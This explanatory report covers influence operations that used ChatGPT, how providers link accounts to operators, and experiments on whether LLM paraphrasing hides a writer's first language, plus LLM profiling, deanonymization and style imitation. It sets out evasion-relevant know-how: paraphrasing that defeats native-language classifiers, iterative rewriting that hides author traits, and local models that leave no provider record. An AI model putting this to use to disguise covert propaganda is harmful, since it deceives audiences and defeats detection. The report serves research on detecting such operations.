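
The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its users connected through VPNs and mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used the chatbot mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to translate and edit, and to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. But in most cases, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models.

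The reports described how the group ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". It recruited researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI concluded the users controlled the centre because they discussed wages, hiring and firing. More than 60 articles appeared through the centre, many with original research. As with Peace Data, the foreign operators' language errors did not matter because local writers wrote the articles.

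The operation's widest reach came from a forged email. The users claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Some Ukrainians regard Bandera as a hero, while many Poles revile him because his movement killed Polish civilians. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish outlet then covered the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) gives this sequence.

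OpenAI rated Dark Clark in category 5, according to Johnson, Bot Mutiny and Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The company had never rated an operation so high. Johnson connects the rating to fact-checks and official denials. In Bolivia, for example, the government denied a claim in a fake recording that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. NPR attributes the rating to a political figure's public response, an explanation that fits the definition of category 5 more closely.

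The rating doesn't mean that AI gave the operation its reach, or that AI made it five times as effective as one in category 1. A forged official email has to sound official, so good Spanish probably mattered at the start. After that, the story spread because real schools held events, real journalists wrote about them, and the subject was already painful in Poland. OpenAI warned against taking the operators' claims of success at face value, because they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. It could confirm that the Peruvian and Polish articles appeared, but it is harder to prove that the email caused a particular school to hold an event.

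The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT much more directly to improve English. Its users, who mainly wrote instructions in Persian, had the model refine long English articles about the war between the US and Iran and draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists at about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

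Refining an article falls between correcting and paraphrasing. This case differs from the others in 2026 because the model was given an English draft, which might have contained traces of Persian for it to remove. Comparing the drafts with the published articles could show which traces survived, but the drafts remain in OpenAI's records.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write in a way that read as authentic, and that a similar operation would have struggled more a few years earlier. The number of articles supports this, since editors would probably have rejected some of them if the English had been poor. That reasoning doesn't apply to every outlet, because one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without staff review. But NBC News reported that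 the UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, which suggests that they were convincing enough to be accepted repeatedly.

The Iranian users also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI put them in category 2. It put the articles in category 4, and one of the outlets that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same people used the same model for both, so the difference again depended much more on who published the text than on how well it was written.

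### How a provider connects an account to an operator

Most of these users made little effort to hide their language when instructing the chatbot. They had no reason to write in English when the chatbot accepted Russian or Persian. Investigators might once have found evidence of a writer's first language in a public comment. That evidence had moved to private instructions, where it was much clearer, because a fluent instruction in Russian leaves little doubt that the writer knows the language.

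The script in which users type their instructions can contradict their cover story. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a suspected attempt to recruit American officials and analysts. The users wrote English emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm, but gave their instructions in Simplified Chinese characters, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. The emails alone would not have revealed this mismatch. The users were also mostly active during business hours in mainland China.

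A user's language alone can't show that an account belongs to an influence operation, because nearly all Russian speakers who ask chatbots for English text have ordinary reasons. A provider therefore needs to know what the user is trying to do, which the requests can reveal. The No Bell user stated that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Users may also ask for dozens of comments on the same subject written as if by different people, which is hard to explain innocently.

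Investigators can then find where the text was posted by searching social media for its exact words, because the provider has a copy of every comment its model writes. In the Fish Food case, this led from the ChatGPT account to English comments by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Those accounts may lead to others that share their links or post the same images. Outside researchers can follow such connections too, but the provider starts with the text and knows who requested it. Exact matches are harder to find if the operator rewrites the comments before posting.

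An operator's other work on the same chatbot account can help identify their employer. Users in the Russian operation "Stop News" promoted a fake African news brand and also wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. OpenAI (2025) took this combination as a sign that a commercial company was running influence operations for hire alongside its normal advertising work. Someone who saw only the news brand's posts would not have known about the advertisements.

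Work reports are the most revealing material because operators write them for people who already know about the operation. They may name targets, describe methods and count results. They can also be wrong, since employees want to impress their managers, and Dark Clark's users claimed other people's successes. A report is therefore better evidence of who was giving orders and what the group was trying to do than of what it achieved.

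### What a provider misses

OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia or China, so operators there connect through VPNs, which hide their location. OpenAI still concluded that the accounts in these cases probably came from Russia, China or Iran, usually with a qualifier such as "likely" or "very likely". It gives some of its reasons, such as the language of the instructions and the contents of work reports. It reveals much less about technical evidence, perhaps because operators would use it to hide better. Readers therefore cannot judge how reliable these attributions are.

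An operator can also spread the work among several companies. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image instructions for Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), links an operation that Anthropic exposed that year to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had stopped in 2024. The connection became visible only because both companies published their findings. Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's businesses, apparently paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Lautman reports that the research group INPACT found invoices for both. Dark Clark's users often asked about Politology and claimed credit for some of its past activities, but neither OpenAI nor INPACT established that they belonged to it.

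A model that runs on the operator's own computers leaves no record with any provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters, and use it without an account. The clearest evidence that influence operators do this is in OpenAI's February 2026 report, which describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to the report, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also suggested that it was part of a programme that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and ran Chinese models on its own machines.

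OpenAI learned about the local models only because a user asked its chatbot to help edit reports that mentioned them. If the user had edited the reports with a local model too, the company would have seen only the refused request. Published cases must therefore over-represent operators who are careless or who don't mind a foreign company reading their instructions. The lists of known trolls that researchers used to train classifiers had a similar bias towards people who had been caught.

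A company also decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it stops misuse. It had a more direct stake in its June 2026 report, which covered foreign accounts that criticised data centres and a related network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI acknowledged that the data centre campaign had exploited genuine concerns and did not appear to have shifted public opinion. Its findings about the accounts may well be right, but OpenAI is building data centres and benefits when the public associates opposition to them with China. Outsiders cannot check whether it gave the same attention to campaigns in favour of data centres.

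Outsiders can verify the public part of many of these cases. Journalists found the invented authors' articles and called a scholar whose name the Burke Institute had used. They could not read the Russian instructions, inspect the account data or compare the Iranian drafts with the finished articles. Providers also do not publish how many suspicious accounts they investigated and cleared, so outsiders cannot calculate their false positive rate or estimate how many operators they missed.

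## How much of the first language survives rewriting: the 2026 experiments

Outsiders cannot compare the Iranian operators' drafts with the text that ChatGPT returned, but researchers can take English by people whose first language they know, have software rewrite it, and check whether a classifier can still identify that language. Two studies from the spring of 2026 did this in detail, one with learners' essays and the other with abstracts of research papers. Correcting only the errors did very little to hide the writer's first language, while a full paraphrase of an essay hid it about seven times out of ten.

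### From corrected essays to paraphrased ones

Uluslu and colleagues used 450 essays from the Write & Improve service, 50 by speakers of each of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. The essays averaged 193 words, and none had fewer than 100. The researchers left out essays at the lowest of the six levels on the European scale of language ability.

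The researchers compared the originals with four edited versions. Human experts corrected only the errors in the first, and a specialised program tried to do the same in the second. GPT-4o-mini produced the other two, one by correcting the grammar with no limit on what else it could change, and the other by paraphrasing the whole text.

GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, then chose the writer's first language from the nine languages and "Other", without special training for the task. The researchers masked names and non-English words because Uluslu and colleagues had shown in 2025 how easily such clues mislead a model. They also asked about each text three times with the options in a different order and averaged the results, since models tend to pick options in certain positions in a list. As a check, they repeated the test with Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model.

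| Version of the essay | Words that differ from the experts' correction, per 100 | Correct answers, GPT-4o | Correct answers, Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Errors corrected by experts | 0 | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Errors corrected by a program | 10 | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended correction | 26 | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| Paraphrase | 54 | 28.7% | 25.3% |

GPT-4o identified the first language of 400 original essays and still identified 383 after experts had corrected the errors, so very few of its correct answers depended on errors alone. Qwen3.6-Plus, the weaker classifier, relied more on errors, and its accuracy fell ten percentage points after the same corrections. Both models did much worse when GPT-4o-mini was free to smooth the phrasing, as chatbots do when people ask them to fix their grammar.

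The edited texts kept most of their meaning, so the classifier was mostly given the same ideas in different words. On an automatic measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the open-ended corrections scored 0.92 against the experts' versions and the paraphrases scored 0.85.

The Hindi speaker who wrote "the way how to learn english" also wrote, in the same sentence, that most learners "searches online method". The experts changed this to "search for an online method", the open-ended correction to "look for online methods", and the paraphrase to "turn to online methods". The essay also contained the phrase "to live well in this world", which may be a literal translation of a Hindi expression. The program's correction kept it, and the open-ended correction left it almost unchanged, but the paraphrase replaced it with "navigating the world effectively".

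GPT-4o classified the original, the program's correction and the open-ended correction as "Hindi", and the paraphrase as "Chinese" with low confidence. The change is consistent with the loss of the literal phrases, but the paraphrase replaced several of them at once, so this one essay can't show which phrase the classification depended on.

GPT-4o became less confident as the editing increased, but its accuracy fell further. On the originals, it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 92.4%, close to its accuracy of 88.9%. On the paraphrases, the average probability was 56.4%, but the model was right only 28.7% of the time. An investigator who relied on the model's confidence in those cases would expect it to be right about twice as often as it was.

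### How much better than guessing

Random guesses among the ten options would be right 10% of the time. "Other" was never the correct answer, so guessing only among the nine languages would be right 11.1% of the time, or on 50 essays. GPT-4o was right on 129 of the paraphrases, far more than luck could explain.

Favouring one language can't explain the result either, because the nine groups were the same size. A classifier that always answered "Spanish" would be right about only the 50 essays by Spanish speakers, out of 450, which is again 11.1%. The paraphrases must have kept something that pointed to the writers' backgrounds, although it may have been content rather than language.

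A model's bias towards one language distorts its score for that language. GPT-4o correctly identified the writer's first language in 48% of the paraphrases of Spanish speakers' essays, 46% for Hindi speakers and 40% for Chinese speakers. The overall result implies an average of about 21% for the other six groups. But when GPT-4o was uncertain, it often answered "Spanish" whoever had written the essay, so many of its correct Spanish answers may have been default guesses. Qwen3.6-Plus did the same with "Chinese". Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each model links generic learner English with the learner group most common in its training data.

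A likelihood ratio would show how strongly the answer "Spanish" indicates a Spanish speaker. Suppose GPT-4o gave that answer for 48% of the Spanish speakers' paraphrases and for 40% of everyone else's (the second figure is invented). The ratio would be 1.2, so the answer would be almost no evidence, despite the high score.

The Hindi and Chinese results are harder to dismiss, because neither language was GPT-4o's usual default. Some paraphrases kept the writer's sentence structure, word choices or discourse habits. Others may have kept cultural content that masking names does not remove. For example, a description of a family's wedding customs can point to India even in perfect English, which would be a real trace of the writer but not an effect of Hindi on their English.

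The Chinese result is weaker evidence than the Hindi one. The Hindi speaker's paraphrased essay was labeled "Chinese", which suggests that some uncertain cases also received that label. With only 50 essays per language, each of the three scores could easily be off by 14 percentage points, so their order means little.

### Researchers' English before and after ChatGPT

Learners make many errors, but influence operators may write quite well, so Utami and Sasano studied people who write English for a living. They asked whether a writer's first language had become harder to detect in research papers over the years, and then whether a model could remove the signs that remained.

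Papers don't state their authors' first languages, so the researchers inferred them. They used a language model to guess the two most likely countries of origin from each author's name, and kept the label only if the author also worked in one of those countries. They excluded papers with more than five authors and non-native authors who had a second post in an English-speaking country. The first, second and last authors all had to have the same country label, and the researchers treated that country's main language as the paper's first language. In *Can We Still Hear the Accent?*, the March 2026 version of the study, Utami and Sasano report that they collected and checked the newest papers entirely by hand.

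These labels are good guesses, but they favour people whose names are typical of where they work. An American researcher with a Korean name would probably be left out, and a Chinese researcher who grew up speaking English could be mislabelled.

The test set contained 1,200 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology. It covered American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, with 50 abstracts per group from each of three periods. The researchers used some abstracts twice where there were too few papers, as for Korean in the earliest period. The first period ended in 2015, before Google introduced neural machine translation, which was much more fluent than earlier systems. The third began in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

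They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,600 other abstracts from 1999 to 2021. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125.

| Period | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Accuracy, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.650 | 0.628 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.633 | 0.590 |

Both classifiers lost more accuracy between the first two periods than between the last two, and only the first drop was statistically significant. The second drop may have been even smaller for Gemma 3 than the table suggests. Its results for the eight groups in 2023–2025 average 0.615, and with groups of equal size that average should match the overall accuracy.

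Utami and Sasano conclude that researchers' English was becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, and that the largest change coincided with neural machine translation. The first claim is well supported, but the samples are too small to show when the largest change happened. With 400 abstracts per period, Qwen3's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points after 2022 to a rise of about 5. A statistically significant fall followed by an insignificant one doesn't show that the two falls differed in size.

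The comparison also doesn't show what caused the change. The researchers don't know which authors used a translator or a chatbot, and they acknowledge that changes in the papers' topics over the same years could have affected the results.

They also measured nine features of the writing, including how often authors used "a", "an" and "the". In the first period, Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors used fewer articles than European authors, as one would expect from their first languages. By 2023–2025 the gap had narrowed, largely because European authors had started using fewer. Low article counts had become normal in these abstracts, so they were a weaker sign that an author's first language lacked articles.

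### Why Chinese stood out

The results for single languages are F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of the classifier's labels for a language that are right) and recall (the share of that language's abstracts that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both rates are high.

High recall can be misleading without precision. In the newest period, Qwen3 correctly labelled 98% of the Korean authors' abstracts, but its precision was only 46%. It called about 106 of the 400 abstracts Korean, and other people had written 57 of them. "Korean" seems to have become its default label, as "Spanish" was for GPT-4o. Qwen3 used "Japanese" too rarely. It was right every time it gave that label, but it identified only 30% of the Japanese authors' abstracts. Its F1 score for Japanese fell from 0.758 in the first period to 0.462 in the last.

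The F1 scores for Chinese hardly changed. Qwen3 scored 0.876, 0.815 and 0.869 for the three periods, and Gemma 3 scored 0.812, 0.737 and 0.885. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which might alter their English differently than American models do, but they call this speculative.

The papers' topics are another possible explanation. The classifiers used each paper's title as well as its abstract, and the researchers don't describe masking names or topics. Authors in China may well write about processing Chinese more often than authors elsewhere do. If so, a classifier could still recognise their papers however much their English changed.

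### Rewriting the same abstracts

In the second part of the study, Utami and Sasano had Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts from all three periods, using three instructions that ranged from proofreading to raising the text to the standard of a high-quality publication. No model classified text that it had rewritten. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the eight groups. "The other model" means Gemma 3 when Qwen3 was the classifier, and Qwen3 when Gemma 3 was.

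| Period | Classifier | Unedited | Rewritten by the other model | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | Qwen3 | 0.726 | 0.372 | 0.462 |
| Up to 2015 | Gemma 3 | 0.715 | 0.569 | 0.528 |
| 2016–2022 | Qwen3 | 0.637 | 0.348 | 0.436 |
| 2016–2022 | Gemma 3 | 0.614 | 0.456 | 0.413 |
| 2023–2025 | Qwen3 | 0.620 | 0.410 | 0.396 |
| 2023–2025 | Gemma 3 | 0.598 | 0.335 | 0.400 |

Rewriting lowered F1 by 0.146 to 0.354. Even the smallest drop was larger than the decline from the first period to the last, which was 0.106 for Qwen3 and 0.117 for Gemma 3. The test also kept the authors and topics the same, which avoids the main weakness of the historical comparison.

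The newest abstracts lost about as much of the trace of their writers' first language as the older ones did. Even if many of the recent writers had already used a chatbot, their abstracts evidently still contained plenty for another model to remove.

Utami and Sasano describe the drops as an upper bound on what happens in practice, since real authors edit selectively and some don't use a model at all. That is reasonable for honest researchers, but the drop could be larger for someone trying to hide their background, because the scores average light proofreading with heavier rewriting. The effect of proofreading alone can't be separated from that average, so the study can't confirm the sharp increase in effect from correction to paraphrase seen in the essays.

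The test also gives some evidence on whether rewritten text passes for a native speaker's. Uluslu and colleagues could not examine this, because they told their classifier that every writer was a learner and gave it no option for native speakers. In the study of abstracts, "American" was one of the possible answers. Before rewriting, Qwen3 labelled about 7% of the pre-2016 abstracts by non-American authors as American. After GPT-4o rewrote them, the share rose to about 22%, according to a calculation from the study's precision and recall figures. For the newest abstracts, it rose only from about 13% to 17%.

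Most of the rewritten abstracts therefore still didn't pass as American. Some of those that did were by British authors, whose English also became harder to identify. Qwen3 correctly classified 56% of the British abstracts from before 2016 as British, but only 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them.

The rewriting test also casts doubt on the idea that Chinese models preserve Chinese authors' style. Gemma 3 recognised 92% of the newest Chinese abstracts before rewriting and 47% afterwards, whether GPT-4o or the Chinese model Qwen3 rewrote them. Qwen3 did preserve somewhat more than GPT-4o on older abstracts, so the explanation may be partly right, but it can't account for the newest papers, which it was meant to explain.

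### Training a classifier on paraphrases

Neither study trained its classifier on rewritten text. GPT-4o had no training for the task and was prompted to consider grammatical errors, among other clues, though such errors were of little use in a paraphrase. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were trained for it on abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. A classifier trained on many paraphrased texts from speakers of each language might learn which clues survive.

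An older experiment suggests that it would. Marx Larre (2023), in *Effects of paraphrasing and demographic metadata on NLI classification performance*, used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to paraphrase two collections of English texts. One was the ICLE collection of essays by students with sixteen first languages, including Russian. The other was a set of customer reviews from the website Trustpilot by people in Denmark, France and Germany. The reviews averaged only 54 words, so they were much closer in length to social media posts than the essays were.

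Marx Larre trained two kinds of classifier: an SVM that counted words and word pairs, and the language model BERT. The scores below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Texts | Classifier | Trained and tested on originals | Trained and tested on paraphrases | Trained on originals, tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | SVM | 83.75 | 71.87 | 66.80 |
| Essays | BERT | 75.79 | 64.79 | 60.59 |
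| Reviews | SVM | 72.58 | 65.30 | 61.24 |
| Reviews | BERT | 77.30 | 70.36 | 65.65 |

Classifiers trained on paraphrases lost between 7 and 12 points, far less than classifiers lost in the 2026 study of essays. The last column shows that this training helped. It gives the scores of classifiers trained only on originals and tested on a mix of originals and paraphrases. Even with the easier originals included, they scored lower than the classifiers trained on paraphrases did on paraphrases alone.

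Much of the gain may come from content. In ICLE, speakers of a single language had written all the essays on several topics, and a paraphrase keeps the topic, so a classifier could still use it to infer the first language. Reviewers in Denmark may also mention Danish shops. Danish reviews were by far the most common, so a classifier could also score well by favouring Danish.

GPT-3's paraphrases also often stayed close to the original. It changed "some very good books written in our modern world" to "some excellent books written in our contemporary society", replacing several words but keeping the structure. A newer model might have kept less of the original.

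This thesis also reports the only result for Russian among these rewriting experiments. Before paraphrasing, both classifiers identified Russian speakers' essays about as well as the average for all sixteen languages. Afterwards they did slightly worse on Russian than average, and for BERT the difference was statistically significant. These results give no sign that traces of Russian are unusually likely to survive paraphrasing.

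### Translated text

Neither of the main 2026 studies tested translated text, but older research found traces of the source language in it. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), simple classifiers can reliably identify both translated text and the language it came from. The paper attributes this finding to work published in 2011, before neural machine translation.

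The evidence on newer systems concerns whether a text is a translation, not which language it was translated from. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an SVM to separate original English speeches in the European Parliament from human translations of speeches given in ten other languages. It used features such as function words, sentence length and part-of-speech sequences, and was right 99.4% of the time. They trained it only on human work so that it would learn general signs of translation rather than the quirks of one machine translation system.

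The passages were about 2,000 tokens long, many times the length of a social media comment. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because Valentini and colleagues found that text written directly by language models, even in English, shows some signs of translation too. A comment that a model wrote directly in English for an American user could therefore look translated.

General-purpose chatbots are poor at recognising machine translation. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three models released in 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whether single English sentences had been translated by a person or a machine. Without examples to learn from, the models recognised 14% to 30% of the machine translations.

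On European Union legislation, the chatbots were wrong more often than right. They labeled 16% to 23% of the machine translations as "machine", but 26% to 32% of the human ones. A yes from one of these chatbots would not have helped an investigator tell whether a post was machine-translated.

Yemanberhan and colleagues tested how well classifiers could distinguish machine translation from human translation. Classifiers trained for this task were much more accurate on legislation translated by the systems they had trained on. They missed more machine translations when the subject or the translation system was not in their training data. Passages of up to 300 tokens gave better results than single sentences. Even a perfect score on this test would not show whether the original was in Russian or Persian.

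### Text written from an instruction

Most of the social media comments in OpenAI's 2026 cases began as instructions, and neither main study tested text of this kind. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) come closest in *Lost in Translation*. They took real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots and had a model translate them into English of varying quality. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models and compared the English of the requests with that of the answers.

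The models mostly did not repeat spelling or grammar errors, but requests with weak organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to produce answers with the same weaknesses. Some deeper features of a user's writing can therefore appear in text the user never drafted. These features also lasted longest in the edited essays.

This is still far from showing that a first language survives. Poor organisation is common among inexperienced writers everywhere, so it doesn't point to Chinese. A model imitated the weak English in the requests, and another model graded the answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested the grader on 656 texts by learners, the correlation between its scores and the writers' known proficiency was only 0.47. Some requests asked for editing or translation, so not all of the answers were new writing.

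The experiment also assumes that the user writes the request in English. The Russian and Chinese operators whom OpenAI described mostly used their own languages. None of these experiments tested that method, which would mean giving a model the same request for comments in Russian and in English and checking whether a classifier could tell the two sets of comments apart.

### From essays to fake accounts

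The essays are probably the best guide to an operator who writes a draft in English and asks a chatbot to improve it, as the Iranians did with their articles. A classifier may still have most of its evidence if the chatbot only corrects errors, but after a full paraphrase, a single text of 200 words is unlikely to be enough to identify the writer's first language. The exact percentages probably won't carry over, because the two main studies included no Russian or Persian speakers and no political writing for a general audience. Both also tested only English, while Trolling Stone's articles, for example, were in Spanish.

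The software has also changed since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o came out in 2024. A newer model might follow a request for light correction more closely, which would preserve more traces of the first language, or write more idiomatically, which would preserve fewer. Classifiers have improved as well. The token-probability method that Uluslu and colleagues published in October 2026 beat GPT-4o's score on the unedited essays by about three percentage points, but they did not test it on the edited versions.

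Weak evidence can add up across an account's posts, since an account usually has more than one. Suppose a classifier labels as Russian 30% of paraphrased texts by Russian speakers and 10% of those by native English speakers. Both numbers are invented, although the first is close to GPT-4o's accuracy on the paraphrased essays. If the classifier labels twelve of an account's forty paraphrased texts as Russian, the combined likelihood ratio is about 470. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the probability that the writer is a Russian speaker is then about 82%.

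Forty texts as long as the essays come to nearly 8,000 words, or more than 250 comments of 30 words each. The calculation also assumes that one person wrote everything and that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but the mistakes may be correlated. If the classifier defaults to "Spanish" when the evidence is weak, more paraphrased comments by a Russian speaker will only make Spanish look more certain.

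To avoid that mistake, an investigator would need to know how the classifier labels paraphrased text from each group, including native English speakers. Someone would have to collect English written by Russian speakers, Persian speakers and Americans, have current models rewrite it, and test the classifier on short posts grouped by author. The 2023 thesis trained classifiers on paraphrases but did not group texts by author, and its data included no Persian speakers or native English speakers.

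## Whether models can imitate a particular person or community

Rewriting can hide an operator's first language, but the account must still sound like the person it claims to be. A supposed nurse in Ohio should seem the right age, know her job and sound like other Ohioans. Language models are good at spotting clues to such traits in people's writing. They are much worse at reproducing a particular person's voice, although casual readers may not notice.

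### Inferring personal traits from posts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine models could profile Reddit users. They collected 520 profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to 2016 and asked each model to infer up to eight traits. In an example they invented to resemble real comments, a commuter complains about "waiting for a hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions make hook turns, turning right from the left-hand lane.

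GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), followed by relationship status, current location (86.2%), age (78.3%) and occupation (71.6%). It did worst on income (62.5%).

GPT-4 came close to careful human readers when users had given something away, at about a hundredth of the cost. This doesn't mean that it could work out the income of most Reddit users, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such details and scored only the traits they felt fairly sure about. A guess counted as right if it matched their own reading of the profile.

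Masking identifying details removed only some of the clues. The researchers used a Microsoft tool to replace places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details with asterisks, but GPT-4 still inferred users' locations correctly about 55% of the time. Masking worked best when users had stated a trait outright. For the traits that people had found hardest to infer, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues were in local phrases and context.

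### Rewriting a text to hide its author

A model that can find such clues can also remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) paired two copies of GPT-4. One inferred the traits of a text's author and explained which clues it had used, and the other rewrote the passages containing them. The first copy then tried again on the new version, and the process repeated for several rounds.

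On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 could infer 86.7% of the traits from the original comments and 66.3% after the Microsoft tool had masked them. Three rounds of rewriting with feedback reduced the share to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without feedback, five rounds hid less than two rounds with it. In the Burke Institute campaign, the Russian users who told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues to their origin were closer to rewriting without feedback, unless they checked the results themselves.

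Staab and colleagues tried Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, and it made the traits only slightly harder to infer. In the experiment with learners' essays, by contrast, a paraphrase hid most writers' first language. The difference makes sense because a paraphrase changes how a sentence is built but keeps its meaning, and people usually reveal their job or home town through what they say.

Location shows which information is hardest to remove. The table gives the share of correct guesses by GPT-4.

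| Version of the comments | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked by the Microsoft tool | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| Rewritten, one round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Rewritten, two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Rewritten, three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

A rewriter can replace the name of a local bar with "a bar", but hints about the country can appear throughout a text. Some of the remaining correct guesses may also be luck, since "United States" is a safe guess for a Reddit user. GPT-4's self-reports indicated that after the rewriting it relied less on direct evidence and more on general likelihood, for example by assuming that someone who writes about shades of lipstick is a woman.

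Someone who only wants privacy can leave out where they live, but an operator has the harder task of replacing true clues with false ones that fit together. The test used GPT-4 both to guide the rewriting and to judge the result, and Staab and colleagues warn that a more capable model might find clues that GPT-4 missed.

### Linking accounts to people

Newer models can sometimes identify a person from a summary of their posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

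In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the likeliest account from a shortlist, and GPT-5.2 then checked the match. When the system was set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the right accounts. An older method, which compared lists of employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

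They also split each of 5,000 Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and treated the parts as separate accounts. Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller OpenAI model correctly matched about a third of the pairs at the same precision.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify. Every account in the matching tests also had a true match, but an investigator can't assume that one exists.

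The models worked mainly from what people had revealed about their lives and interests. An operator who poses as a nurse reveals little that is true, so the method would rarely lead to the operator's real name. It might still link two personas that share hobbies and opinions. In a test on film discussions, GPT-5.2 matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history, but 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

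### Imitating one person

Some operators want to pass for a real individual, as Secondary Infektion did when it forged an article in the name of Dominic Grieve. People who try this without a language model often copy a habit without understanding it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists could tell that he put them in different places in a sentence than she did.

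A language model can copy many writing habits at once. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. They gave each model five texts by the same person and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth in that person's style. They then used an authorship verification program to check whether the model's version and the real sixth text appeared to have the same author, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, to check whether the model's version appeared to be written by a person or a machine.

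| Kind of text | Judged to be by the right author: GPT-4o without examples | Judged to be by the right author: GPT-4o with five examples | Passed as human: GPT-4o | Passed as human: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.1% | 95.3% | 0.1% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 85.0% | 96.2% | 16.9% | 54.3% |
| Reddit posts | 56.7% | 63.7% | 0.7% | 20.8% |
| Blog posts | 8.2% | 19.4% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

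The high scores for news are misleading. GPT-4o did almost as well when it had seen none of the journalist's articles, so the scoring program must have been responding largely to the shared content and the conventions of news writing. Blogs are a better test of personal style, and the models seldom imitated bloggers successfully even with five examples. Giving the models ten examples instead of two made little difference.

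GPTZero classified at least 99% of the genuine texts as human, so it could distinguish most of the imitations from them. But when Wang and colleagues chose examples of about the same length as the text to be written, the share of imitated Reddit posts that passed as human rose from 11% to 52%, averaged over three models, while the share for news and emails fell. Wang and colleagues caution that GPTZero may be tuned to catch OpenAI's models, which would exaggerate the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini.

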